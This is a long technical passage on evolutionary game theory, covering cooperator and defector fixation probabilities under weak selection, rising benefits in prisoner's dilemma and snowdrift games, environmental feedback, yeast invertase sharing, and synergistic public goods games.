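For N = 100, w = 0.001, c = 1 and p = 2, a single cooperator's fixation probability is about 0.00950 if the benefit stays constant (q = 0) and 0.00948 if it rises (q = 0.1). Both are below the neutral value of 0.01. Almost all of the disadvantage comes from the cost, and the rise in the benefit adds a little.

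The growth in the benefit adds to the effect of the cost because a defector has one more cooperative partner than a cooperator does, and that partner becomes more valuable as the benefit rises. In a large population, the growth has the same effect as raising the cost from c to c + q/3. The one third is the average share of cooperators over an invasion, with the weights that Ohtsuki and colleagues found. The same factor appears in Xu and colleagues' calculation, which sets c = 1 and compares the coefficients A1 = 2p − q − 6 and B1 = 2p + q. The difference, A1 − B1, is −6 − 2q, where the 6 comes from the cost and the 2q from the growth.

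Defectors gain more from the growth than cooperators lose. The expansion for a lone defector weights each count by j instead of N − j, which gives

ρ_D ≈ 1/N + (w/2N)[c(N − 1) + p + q(2N − 1)/3].

In the example, ρ_D rises from 0.01051 to 0.01054, about twice the fall in ρ_C. A defector's invasion starts in a population full of cooperators, where the benefit is highest.

If the benefit depends on the share of cooperators, q is the total rise divided by N. The growth term then becomes negligible compared with the cost as the population gets larger, so the answer is the same.

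The claim that growth makes matters worse depends on weak selection, at least when fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff. A higher benefit raises everyone's fitness, so a payoff gap of about 1 matters less in proportion. At w = 0.1 this effect outweighs the harm from growth. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about two in a million without growth (q = 0) and nine in a million with q = 0.1, which is still about a thousand times lower than a neutral newcomer's.

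### The objection that a cooperator raises its own benefit

The lead compares a cooperator and a defector who live in the same population. Someone deciding whether to cooperate might make a different comparison. If a defector switches, the number of cooperators goes from j to j + 1, and everything it receives from the others becomes more valuable. Its payoff changes by

[b(j + 1) − b(j)] j/(N − 1) − c = qj/(N − 1) − c.

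With q = 0.1 and c = 1, the change in a defector's payoff from switching to cooperation is at most −0.9. But if q = 2, switching raises the payoff of any defector who faces at least 50 cooperators in a population of 100. A sole defector among 99 cooperators earns 200, and would earn 201 if it cooperated. It seems odd that selection should favour defection in a population where defectors would earn more by cooperating.

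This is because the other 99 gain more from the switch than the defector does. They earn 196.98 each while it defects and 201 once it switches. By holding out, the defector gives up 1 but lowers each of the others' payoffs by about 4, which leaves it about 3 ahead. Reproduction and imitation depend on how payoffs compare in the current population, so the defector's strategy spreads.

Hauert and McAvoy make the same argument for a public goods game in which the whole population forms one group. Suppose ten individuals can each contribute 1 to a pool, which is multiplied by 15 and divided equally among them. Each contribution returns 1.5 to everyone, so contributing brings a net gain of 0.5, whatever the others do. Non-contributors still earn 1 more than contributors at every count, because they receive the same return without contributing. The ratio γ_j is therefore e^(wc) at every count,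 whatever the multiplication factor, and ρ_C equals the ceiling given above. For w = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.061, compared with a neutral value of 0.1. Selection favours withholding a contribution, which in this game is spite in the biologists' sense of accepting a loss to inflict a larger one on others.

The objection is right about people who work out what would happen if they switched strategy. If everyone revised their behaviour in that way, universal cooperation would be stable in the example with q = 2. But the objection fails for any process in which strategies spread because the individuals using them do better than others, and fixation probabilities describe processes of this kind.

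The objection also depends on a strong assumption about the benefit. An individual gains by switching to cooperation only if one extra cooperator raises the value of every cooperative act by more than c. If the benefit depends on the share of cooperators and rises by 10 in total, one switch raises it by 0.1 in a population of 100 and by 0.001 in a population of 10,000. So in a large population, switching usually doesn't benefit the individual, even by the objector's own reckoning.

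### What a positive answer requires

Payoffs that rise with the number of cooperators can favour cooperation, by either test, only if cooperators earn more than defectors at some cooperator count between 1 and N − 1. Even then, a small lead at a few high counts will not make the weighted sum positive.

To meet this condition, cooperators have to receive more of the benefit than defectors do. As the public goods game with ten players shows, a cooperator's profit from its own act isn't enough if defectors profit from that act even more.

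Small groups can keep some cooperators apart from defectors. In the three-player public goods game where the multiplication factor equals the number of contributors, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in every mixed group. Yet when 80% of a large population cooperates and groups form at random, cooperators earn 1.36 on average and defectors 0.96. This happens because 64% of cooperators are in groups with two other cooperators, where each member earns 2, and no defector can be in such a group. Hauert and McAvoy call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses in the overall average. When the group is the entire population, there are no other groups to average over, so the reversal cannot happen.

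### Is a game that passes still a prisoner's dilemma?

Xu and colleagues call their game a prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S at any given number of cooperators. Usage of the term differs for larger groups.

In the strict usage, which Eriksson and Lindgren set out in *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, an n-player prisoner's dilemma meets three conditions. A player scores more by defecting than by cooperating, however many others cooperate. Scores rise with the number of cooperators, and the group's total rises whenever one player switches to cooperation. Rising payoffs are therefore part of the definition, and they do not help cooperation in a well-mixed population with randomly formed groups. A defector there has on average slightly more cooperators around it than a cooperator has, and does better with any given number of them.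 If a growing benefit makes cooperating the better choice, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma in this sense. Hauert and McAvoy follow this usage when they compare their game to a stag hunt if returns increase strongly enough with the number of contributors, and to a snowdrift game if returns diminish strongly enough.

In the looser usage, a game is still called a prisoner's dilemma as long as cooperators bear a cost that the defectors in their group avoid. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* (Broom, Pattni and Rychtář, 2018) lists a "Prisoner's Dilemma with variable production function", in which each further cooperator can add more than the last. Pires and Broom study two games called prisoner's dilemmas. In one, cooperators share in what they produce, and selection favours cooperation if the reward is large enough relative to the cost. In the other, which they call the charitable prisoner's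 dilemma, the benefit goes only to the other members of the group, and selection never favours cooperation in a population without structure.

Broom and colleagues separate the two ideas behind the name. One is that defectors do better than cooperators in the same group, and the other is that a cooperator gains by switching to defection. They call a game a social dilemma if both hold for every group, and a relaxed social dilemma if they hold only for some. Neither idea settles what selection does in a well-mixed population:

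| Game | Defectors ahead in every mixed group | Defecting always the better choice | Selection can favour cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, constant benefit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benefit rising with all cooperators, q > c | Yes | No | No |
| Public good shared by the whole population, multiplied by more than N | Yes | No | No |
| Public good in small groups, returns rising steeply | Yes | No | Yes |
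| Snowdrift game | Yes | No | Yes |

*Why humans might help strangers* calls it a mistake to assume that all social dilemmas are n-player prisoner's dilemmas, and notes that cooperation can be stable in other games without relatedness, repeated interaction or any tendency of cooperators to meet one another. Someone who uses the name strictly would agree that those games are not prisoner's dilemmas, while someone who uses it loosely would say that cooperation can evolve in some prisoner's dilemmas, but both would calculate the same lead at every count and make the same prediction. The difference matters more when somebody reports from the field or the laboratory that a species plays a prisoner's dilemma. If the evidence is that defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group, it fits all five rows of the table and leaves open which type will spread.

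## When a lone cooperator gains from its own act

In the snowdrift game, a cooperator shares in the benefit it produces, so a lone cooperator receives a benefit that defectors who meet only each other do not.

### How large a fixed benefit has to be

The payoffs are again R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0, with b above c. Two shovellers clear the same road, so the second adds nothing to anyone's benefit. A cooperator therefore produces a benefit for itself only when it meets a defector. In a large population with a share x of cooperators, its lead over a defector is

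F(x) − G(x) = b(1 − x) − c(1 − x/2).

Cooperators' payoff lead over defectors falls from b − c when cooperators are very rare to −c/2 when nearly everyone cooperates. It is zero when the share of cooperators is x = (2b − 2c)/(2b − c), where an infinite population settles into a stable mixture. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) studies populations where some individuals never change strategy. For c = 1, it gives the same equilibrium share when there are no such individuals.

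The benefit is constant here, so the one-third law applies. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if b − c/2 + 2(b − c) > b, or b > 5c/4. At b = 5c/4, the stable mixture contains exactly one third cooperators. If b lies between c and 5c/4, a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors around it and its strategy tends to spread at first. Its chance of taking over is still below 1/N, because its early gains are too small to make up for what cooperators lose when there are more of them.

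Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion because of an arithmetic error. They set c = 1 and give the condition as 3b − 3/2 > b, which holds for every b above 3/4, so they conclude that cooperation is advantageous in every snowdrift game. The payoffs in their matrix add up to 3b − 5/2, so the condition is b > 1.25 and their conclusion is wrong for b between 1 and 1.25. At b = 1.1, with N = 100 and w = 0.001, their formula for ρ_C gives 0.00995, just under the neutral value of 0.01. At b = 2 it gives 0.01024.

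Small populations need a larger benefit, because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. Under weak selection the exact condition is b > c(5N − 4)/(4N − 8):

| Population size N | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.75c |
| 4 | 2.00c |
| 10 | 1.44c |
| 100 | 1.27c |
| very large | 1.25c |

In a population of two, no benefit is large enough, since the cooperator earns b − c and its only rival earns b.

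In a large population, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D only if b is above 3c/2, which puts the stable mixture above one half cooperators. With b between 5c/4 and 3c/2, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, but a single defector is more likely still. This range matters more as selection gets stronger. For a game whose stable mixture has less than half cooperators, *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* finds that under stronger selection the population stays close to the mixture and the probability that defectors eventually take over rapidly approaches 1.

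### A snowdrift benefit that rises with cooperation

Now let the benefit depend on the share of cooperators, b(x) = p + Qx, so that it starts at p and has risen by Q when everyone cooperates. The condition for large N becomes

4p + Q > 5c.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the growth cancelled out between the two strategies. In the snowdrift game it cancels only when the partner cooperates, because both strategies then receive b(x). When the partner defects, a cooperator receives b(x) from its own work, while a defector receives nothing. During an invasion, cooperators make up on average a quarter of the population when a cooperator meets a defector. A benefit that rises linearly therefore has to pass the old threshold when a quarter of the population cooperates, so the condition is b(1/4) > 5c/4, and a unit of total growth counts only a quarter as much as a unit of constant benefit.

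If b is above 5c/4 from the start, growth does not change the result, and if it starts between c and 5c/4, a small rise is enough. Xu and colleagues exclude a more interesting case by assuming p > c. Take c = 1, p = 0.5 and Q = 4. When hardly anyone cooperates, the cost of clearing the road is twice the benefit, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The lead is −0.5 + 4x − 4x², which is negative up to a share of 15%, positive from there to 85%, and negative again above that. A lone cooperator's descendants die out in an infinite population, but in a finite one the weighted average of the lead is +1/6, so ρ_C exceeds 1/N. It also exceeds ρ_D, since that requires 6p + 2Q > 9c, and here the left side is 11 and the right side is 9. Without the growth, nobody would gain by shovelling at any share, so in this game selection favours cooperation only because the benefit rises.

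When the benefit grows matters as much as how much it grows. Suppose the benefit is zero until a share t of the population cooperates, and B from then on. The weighted integral then gives the condition B(1 − t)³ > 5c/4. B has to exceed 1.7c if the benefit appears when a tenth of the population cooperates, and 10c if it appears when half does. A later benefit has to be larger because few invasions reach one half, and in those that do, cooperators meet fewer and fewer defectors, against whom they would gain from their own act.

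### Between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game

Many situations fall between the two games, in the sense that a cooperator sometimes benefits from its own act and sometimes does not. Xu and colleagues model them as a mixture. A share y of encounters are prisoner's dilemmas, the rest are snowdrift games, and the payoffs are the averages:

R = b − c(1 + y)/2, S = (1 − y)b − c, T = b, P = 0.

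The only payoff in which y reduces the benefit is S, because a cooperator who meets a defector gets something for its work only in the snowdrift encounters. If b is constant, selection in a large population favours cooperation when b > c(5 + y)/(4 − 4y). If b(x) = p + Qx, the condition is

4p + Q > c(5 + y)/(1 − y).

When half the encounters are prisoner's dilemmas, the right side is 11c, so a constant benefit has to exceed 2.75c. A benefit that starts at 2c satisfies the condition only if it rises by more than 3c in total. When nine tenths of encounters are prisoner's dilemmas, the right side is 59c, and a benefit that starts at 2c has to rise by more than 51c. The error in the snowdrift condition also makes the preprint's threshold for constant benefits in mixtures too low by exactly c/2 at every y.

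Xu and colleagues conclude that growth is always enough, however slow it is and however small the share of snowdrift encounters. In their notation, A2 − B2 equals q(1 − y), which is positive whenever y is below 1. The algebra is right, but it relies on a benefit that grows without limit with N. For p = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.1, the last two columns of the table give the smallest population in which selection favours cooperation and the benefit of one cooperative act when everyone in that population cooperates.

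| Share of prisoner's dilemmas y | Constant benefit must exceed | Total rise Q must exceed, if p = 2 | Smallest N at q = 0.1 | Benefit at full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 38 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 14.75 | 51 | 531 | 55.1 |
| 0.99 | 149.75 | 591 | 6,111 | 613.1 |

In the last row, cooperation has an advantage only because an act that costs 1 can yield more than 600. More cooperation elsewhere does not make a cleared road hundreds of times more valuable.

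Growth in the benefit still helps cooperation when the benefit has a ceiling, but only to a limited extent. If b stays at 2c, selection favours cooperation only when fewer than 33% of encounters are prisoner's dilemmas. If b rises from 2c to 10c at full cooperation, this limit rises to 65%. A constant benefit of 10c would raise it to 85%, and no benefit that stays below 10c, constant or rising, can exceed that. So Xu and colleagues are right that growth matters most in the games between the two extremes, but their stronger claim, that any growth is sufficient, does not hold when the benefit has a maximum.

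### Payoffs that reverse when cooperators are rare

A cooperator may also have an advantage while rare because defectors have damaged the shared environment. On an overgrazed pasture, restraint may yield more than grazing harder until the grass recovers. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, model this by reversing the game as cooperation declines. When everyone cooperates, the payoffs are the usual R, S, T and P. When nobody does, the two strategies swap payoffs, so a cooperator receives T from a cooperator and P from a defector, while a defector receives R and S. In between, each payoff is a weighted average, with weight x on the usual game and 1 − x on the reversed one.

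With R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, the payoffs are:

| Payoff to | x near 0 | x = 1/2 | x near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meeting a cooperator | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperator meeting a defector | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Defector meeting a cooperator | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defector meeting a defector | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Here the defectors' payoffs rise with the number of cooperators, but the cooperators' payoffs fall. A lone cooperator does well because it earns 2 from each defector it meets, while the defectors earn 1 from each other.

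In a large population, cooperators' lead over defectors is (1 − 2x)(1 + x), which is positive when x is below one half and negative when it is above. Chen and colleagues find that an infinite population settles at half cooperators from any mixed start. With R = 3, S = 1 and P = 2, this holds for any T above R, so a stronger temptation to defect does not change the outcome. If P is 0 instead, the reversal works against rare cooperators. A cooperator then earns 0 from a defector in the depleted environment, while defectors earn 1 from each other, and a population with few cooperators returns to full defection.

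Chen and colleagues do not calculate fixation probabilities, and the following calculation is not theirs. It puts their payoffs into the weak-selection condition. For large N and any values of the four payoffs, the terms simplify to

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w(P − S)/6 and ρ_D ≈ 1/N + w(T − R)/6.

A lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population depends only on P − S, and a lone defector's only on T − R. The temptation T drops out of the cooperator's chance because, once each count of cooperators is weighted, a high T helps cooperators in the depleted environment exactly as much as it harms them in the intact one. If the intact game is a prisoner's dilemma, P exceeds S and T exceeds R, so selection favours both a lone cooperator and a lone defector. With the payoffs in the table, P − S is 1 and T − R is 2, so the defector gains about twice as much over the neutral chance of 1/N. In a population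 of 100 with w = 0.001, ρ_C is 0.01015 and ρ_D is 0.01034, so ρ_C is above 1/N but below ρ_D. For ρ_C to exceed both, T would have to be below 4.

With these payoffs, the population must also have at least 11 members, because the exact weak-selection condition is N² − 11N + 3 > 0. Each defector can meet one more cooperator than a cooperator can, and in smaller populations this advantage outweighs the reversal.

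Chen and colleagues take the idea of an environment that depends only on the current number of cooperators from *Fixation of cooperation in evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Lv, Li and Zhao, 2024), which builds it into a Moran process. Lv and colleagues also find that selection cannot favour cooperation in extremely small populations, for the specific payoffs they study first. Larger populations are better for cooperation under weak selection, and medium-sized ones are better under intermediate selection. With more general payoffs, the outcome depends on how much a defector would gain by cooperating in the degraded environment. If this gain is small, cooperation does not emerge. If it is larger, population size and selection strength determine which strategy selection favours, unless the incentive to cooperate with a cooperator is large enough that selection always favours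 cooperation.

That dependence on the incentive shows that the result relies heavily on the complete reversal, which Chen and colleagues chose partly to avoid adding parameters. Suppose instead that the cooperators' lead in a fully depleted environment is only a fraction k of the defectors' lead in an intact one. With the payoffs above, the cooperators' weighted average lead is positive only if k exceeds 0.6. If depletion made defection only a little worse than cooperation, a lone cooperator would be at a disadvantage. Anyone applying the model to a fishery or a pasture would need to know how much restraint gains after a collapse, which can't be inferred from the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in good times.

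In most models of environmental feedback, the state of the environment depends on its past. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, began this line of work with a separate variable n for the state of the environment, which cooperators improve and defectors degrade at a limited speed. If cooperation has the higher payoff in a depleted environment and defection in an intact one, the population can cycle, with defectors spreading and degrading an intact environment and cooperators then spreading and restoring it. Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, study such feedback in a population of separate individuals. Stella and Bauso (2021), in *The Impact of Irrational Behaviours in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the same reversal of payoffs as Chen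 and colleagues, but make it depend on n. In Stella and Bauso's example, the population circles around a point where one third cooperate and the environment is half depleted. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, show that in a broad class of such games cycles last only if the environment changes slowly enough compared with strategies. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, find both cycles and stable coexistence in a public goods game in which the returns on cooperation become more likely to diminish as cooperators spread.

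These lagged models are mostly about infinite populations, but the lag also matters for a single newcomer. In Tilman and colleagues' model of a decaying resource, the resource level n moves towards the current share of cooperators, x. If n moves very fast, payoffs depend on x alone, as in Chen and colleagues' game. If n moves very slowly, a lone cooperator in a long-depleted environment keeps its payoff advantage while its descendants spread, perhaps until they take over. A slow environment helps a lone defector among cooperators in the same way, so lag can make both kinds of takeover easier. The fixation probability also depends on the state of the environment when the newcomer appears.

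### Yeast that share their sugar

The best-known laboratory example of a cooperator that gains from its own act is baker's yeast growing on sucrose. Yeast prefers glucose and fructose but can live on sucrose by producing invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two sugars at the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of the sugar, and the rest diffuses away to nearby cells. Making invertase takes energy, so a cell that makes none saves that energy and can still live on its neighbours' sugar.

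Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested a consequence of this in 2009. They grew ordinary yeast with a cheater strain that lacked the invertase gene, in well-mixed sucrose medium. Each day they moved a small sample into fresh medium, and they tracked the share of each strain from different starting mixtures. In most conditions both strains persisted, because each spread when rare until their shares stabilised. The experimenters could shift the outcome by adding glucose or by increasing the growth disadvantage of cooperating. They did the latter by restricting histidine, a nutrient that their cooperator strain could not make.

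A lone cooperator can gain from its own act because growth is most sensitive to sugar when sugar is scarce. Gore and his colleagues measured how growth rate changes with sugar concentration and found that it rises steeply at first and then flattens, roughly as the 0.15th power of the concentration. Doubling the sugar speeds up growth by only about 11%. A cell that makes invertase in a culture where almost no others do is on the steep part of this curve, so even 1% of the sugar it produces makes a large difference to its growth.

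Their model has a producer growing at a rate (0.01 + 0.99x)^0.15 − c and a non-producer at (0.99x)^0.15, where x is the share of producers and full cooperation yields a benefit of 1. The gap between the two benefits, before subtracting the cost, is what a producer gains from its own enzyme:

| Share of producers | Producer's benefit | Non-producer's benefit | Gain from own enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
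| almost none | 0.501 | 0 | 0.501 |
| 1% | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.717 | 0.707 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| almost all | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

A lone producer keeps 1% of its sugar and gets half of the maximum growth benefit from it. Once a tenth of the cells produce, there is enough sugar that a cell gains only 0.01 from its own contribution. Producers spread until this gain falls to the cost of producing, so a cost of 0.01 leads to a stable mixture with about 10% producers.

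In this model, as in those of the earlier sections, everyone's benefit rises with the number of cooperators, and this rise reduces the cooperators' advantage. If growth were proportional to sugar, a producer would gain 0.01 from its own enzyme whatever the share of producers. Producers would then win at every share if the cost were below 0.01 and lose at every share if it were above. But each extra unit of sugar adds less growth, so producers have a large advantage when rare and almost none when common, which lets the two types coexist.

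A lone producer's gain from its own act does not make takeover easier in this case. The average gain under the weight 2(1 − x) is 0.0088, so under weak selection a lone producer does better than a neutral newcomer only if the cost is below 0.0088, slightly stricter than the limit of 0.01 in the proportional case. At this threshold, the stable mixture contains about 12% producers, whereas it would have to contain one third if the producers' lead followed a straight line.

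The share of sugar a producer keeps matters far more. If cells captured 5% of what they produce instead of 1%, the highest cost a lone producer could bear would rise from 0.0088 to 0.034. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports an effect in this direction in a microbial population, and lists partial privatisation among several ways microbes protect cooperation against cheaters.

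None of these results measures the chance that one producer's descendants take over. Gore and his colleagues began with many cells of each strain, in cultures of many thousands of cells or more, so luck played almost no part in which strain spread. They observed a steady mixture, which in a large culture would persist for far longer than any experiment. Producers spread when rare, which shows that their lead is positive at low shares. The lead is also positive at low shares in a snowdrift game with b between c and 5c/4, yet ρ_C is below 1/N there.

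A real lone producer also faces different physical conditions from the one in the model. The model places one producer among a full population of non-producers in a stirred culture and keeps the population size fixed. Laboratory yeast in low concentrations of sucrose cannot grow from a single cell, because the cell recaptures too little of the sugar it releases. Whether the first producer survives then depends on how many cells are around it, which the fixation formulas hold constant.

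Ohtsuki and colleagues' shortcut, which compares the two strains only when a third of the cells are producers, would mislead an experimenter here. At a cost of 0.008, producers grow more slowly than non-producers at that share, but the weighted average across shares still favours them. The experimenter would have to measure both strains' growth at several shares and take that average.

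## When each further cooperator in a group adds more than the last

Each extra yeast cell that makes invertase adds less to growth than the one before it, but in some other forms of cooperation each extra cooperator adds more. In Etosha National Park in Namibia, two lionesses drive prey from either side towards one or two others lying in wait. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* that one or two lionesses can't hunt this way, three can, and four do better still. When the benefit accelerates like this within a small group, cooperators can get a higher average payoff than defectors. This can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma when the benefit depends on the whole population.

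### Synergy and discounting

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, describe accelerating and diminishing benefits with one formula. In a group of n, the k-th cooperator adds (b/n)ω^(k−1) to the payoff of every member, including itself. Each cooperator pays c. In a group with k cooperators a defector therefore earns

(b/n)(1 + ω + ω² + … + ω^(k−1)),

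and a cooperator earns c less. The synergy factor ω is the ratio between what one cooperator adds and what the previous one added. At ω = 1 the game is the ordinary public goods game, below 1 benefits diminish, and above 1 they accelerate.

An individual with k cooperating co-players gains (b/n)ω^k − c by cooperating itself. Each co-player thus multiplies the value of the individual's contribution by ω if it cooperates and by 1 if it doesn't. When a share x of a large population cooperates and groups form at random, the average multiplier per co-player is 1 − x + ωx. There are n − 1 co-players, so the cooperators' lead over defectors is

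F(x) − G(x) = (b/n)(1 − x + ωx)^(n−1) − c.

This lead rises steadily with x if ω is above 1 and falls steadily if ω is below 1, so it is zero at no more than one mixture:

x* = [(cn/b)^(1/(n−1)) − 1]/(ω − 1).

Hauert and colleagues find four possible outcomes in an infinite population. The outcome depends on cn/b, the cost divided by the share of its own benefit that a lone cooperator keeps.

| Outcome | Condition | Two-player counterpart |
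|---|---|---|
| Defectors take over | cn/b > 1 and cn/b > ω^(n−1) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Both types coexist at x* | 1 > cn/b > ω^(n−1) | Snowdrift game |
| Cooperators take over | cn/b < 1 and cn/b < ω^(n−1) | By-product mutualism, in which cooperating always pays the cooperator |
| Cooperators take over only from above x* | ω^(n−1) > cn/b > 1 | Stag hunt |

A lone cooperator has no cooperating co-players, so ω does not affect its payoff. In an infinite population it can spread only if b/n exceeds c, and then accelerating benefits make cooperation the better choice at every frequency. Acceleration therefore changes the outcome only when b/n is below c, where it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

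In groups of five with b = 3 and c = 1, cn/b is 5/3. At ω = 1 each contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4 by contributing, whatever the others do, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If ω is above 1.14, a group of five cooperators resists defection, because the fifth cooperator's share of what it adds exceeds its cost of 1. At ω = 1.5 the invasion barrier x* is 27%.

Larger groups don't necessarily make cooperation harder to sustain. With b = 3, c = 1 and ω = 1.1, full cooperation is unstable in groups of five but stable in groups of 22 or more, because the increments compound. Hauert and colleagues' text reverses this effect of group size for accelerating benefits, although their inequalities are correct. Compounding also limits where the formula can apply. At ω = 1.5 and b = 3, a group of 20 cooperators would give each member a benefit of almost 1,000 from acts that cost 1 each.

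### Why the benefit does not cancel

The argument against a population-wide benefit was that a cooperator and a defector receive the same amount from every cooperator they meet, so that a rise in the benefit cancels out between them. In small groups this is true only of individuals who share a group. Suppose one compares a cooperator with a defector in a population of N. The chance that they are in the same group is (n − 1)/(N − 1). If they are, both receive the same benefit and the cooperator is behind by c. If they are in different groups, their co-players come from the same pool of N − 2 other individuals, and the cooperator's group has the extra contribution (b/n)ω^k while the defector's group doesn't. Putting the two cases together gives

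lead = [(N − n)/(N − 1)] × average of (b/n)ω^k − c.

If the whole population forms one group, the fraction in square brackets is zero and the lead is −c whatever the benefit, as in the ten-player game discussed earlier. The fraction is 5/9 for groups of five in a population of ten, and close to 1 when the population is much larger than the group. For benefits that don't accelerate, this agrees with the result of Pacheco and colleagues. In their example, contributions to a public good are multiplied by 12 and shared within groups of ten. Cooperators do worse than defectors in populations below 55, equally well at 55, and better above it.

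Defectors still earn 1 more than cooperators in every mixed group of the five-player example. At ω = 1.5, four cooperators earn 3.88 each and the defector in their group earns 4.88. If the defector cooperated, each of the five would earn 6.91. Cooperators can nevertheless earn more on average across groups, because of the same Simpson's paradox as in the three-player game.

### The condition for larger groups

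A lone cooperator has an advantage in such games only if the weighted sum given earlier is positive. In that sum, the gain from cooperating with k cooperating co-players has weight n − k. This condition comes from *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (Kurokawa and Ihara, 2009) and *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*. The test of whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D uses the same gains with equal weights. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* shows that this test also holds under strong selection, provided that fitness is an exponential function of payoff.

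Lessard (2011), in *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, proves that the condition with unequal weights also holds for many other models of reproduction, including those that replace the whole population at once. The main requirement is that family sizes are not too uneven, meaning that in a large population, three individuals must be far less likely to share a parent than two are.

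For the five-player example at ω = 1.5, the calculation is:

| Cooperating co-players k | What one's own act adds to one's payoff | Gain after the cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.03 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 2.04 | 1 |

The weighted sum is 2.74, so selection favours cooperation, even though a lone cooperator loses 0.4 and a cooperator with one cooperating co-player loses 0.1. This requires a population of at least 27, because in smaller populations a cooperator too often shares a group with the defectors it competes against. In a population of 100 with w = 0.001, ρ_C is 0.01007, just above the neutral value of 0.01.

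As ω rises from 1, the example passes four thresholds in a large population:

| ω above | Invasion barrier x* at that point | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 100% | A group of cooperators resists defection |
| 1.20 | 68% | A lone defector is less likely to take over than a neutral newcomer |
| 1.26 | 53% | ρ_C exceeds ρ_D |
| 1.38 | 36% | ρ_C exceeds 1/N |

If ω is between 1.26 and 1.38, both fixation probabilities are below 1/N. Each strategy resists a single newcomer of the other type, and cooperation resists better.

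### What the whole group has to gain

If cooperators and defectors in the same group receive the same benefit, both tests simplify. Let B(k) be the benefit to each member when k members cooperate, with B(0) = 0. In the weighted sum, B(k) has weight n − k + 1 in the gain of the k-th cooperator and weight −(n − k) in the gain of the next, which leaves exactly 1. So in a large population, under weak selection,

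ρ_C > 1/N if B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n) > c(1 + 2 + … + n), and

ρ_C > ρ_D if B(n) > cn.

In the example at ω = 1.5, the benefits for one to five cooperators are 0.60, 1.50, 2.85, 4.88 and 7.91. Their sum is 17.74, which exceeds the total cost of 15 on the right. The second test compares only the benefit of full cooperation, 7.91, with 5.

A benefit that accelerates with every added cooperator can pass the first test only if it also passes the second, so each member of a fully cooperative group must receive more than the group's total cost. In the five-player example, each unit of cost has to produce a total benefit of more than 6.3 before a lone cooperator has an advantage. This is plausible for a few hunters who together catch an animal that none of them could catch alone. In a group of 50, each unit would have to produce more than 50. Few forms of cooperation could do that unless, as with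 a warning, one member's benefit does not reduce what is left for the others.

Whether acceleration helps cooperation depends on what one holds fixed. If the first cooperator's contribution stays the same, a higher ω helps because it raises every later B(k), but if the benefit of full cooperation stays the same, acceleration delays the gains and harms a newcomer. In the example, the benefits rise to 7.91 and add up to 17.7. If everything depended on the fifth cooperator, they would add up to only 7.9, which fails the test. If they rose to 7.91 in equal steps of 1.58, they would add up to 23.7, but an individual would then always do better by cooperating, so there would be no dilemma.

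### How high the barrier can be

The one-third law would put the highest acceptable barrier at 33%, but in the example it is 36%, reached at ω = 1.38. For groups of five with other values of b and c, this limit depends only on ω. It is 37% at ω = 1.5, 40% at ω = 2 and 48% at ω = 10, and it approaches 51% as ω grows without bound. The fifth cooperator adds 16 times as much as the first at ω = 2 and 10,000 times as much at ω = 10, so a realistic amount of acceleration raises the limit by only a few percentage points.

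The value of 51% comes from a formula by Kurokawa and Ihara, who study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of n. They show that selection can favour a reciprocator replacing a population of defectors, and generalise the one-third law to

x* < {2/[n(n + 1)]}^(1/(n−1)).

The formula fits a reciprocator that contributes in the first round and afterwards only if every other member contributed in the round before. If its group includes a defector, it loses a fixed amount in the first round and then stops contributing, so it gains from later rounds only if all its co-players are reciprocators. In the weighted sum, the loss has a total weight of n(n + 1)/2 and the gain has weight 1, so the gain must be more than n(n + 1)/2 times the loss. The barrier is the frequency x at which x^(n−1) times the gain equals the loss, which gives the formula. For groups of two, three and four, the limits are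 33%, 41% and 46%, as found earlier for leads of the form −1 + kxᵐ, with m = n − 1.

Earlier work concluded that reciprocity can't explain cooperation in large groups, because the range of starting frequencies from which cooperation succeeds shrinks rapidly as groups grow. But Kurokawa and Ihara find that, under certain conditions, cooperation can evolve more easily in larger groups. The weighted sum shows one way this can happen. Suppose each contribution costs 1 and returns 0.6 to every member, whatever the group size. A reciprocator then loses 0.4 by contributing in the first round if anyone defects, and a full group of reciprocators earns 0.6n − 1 each in every round.

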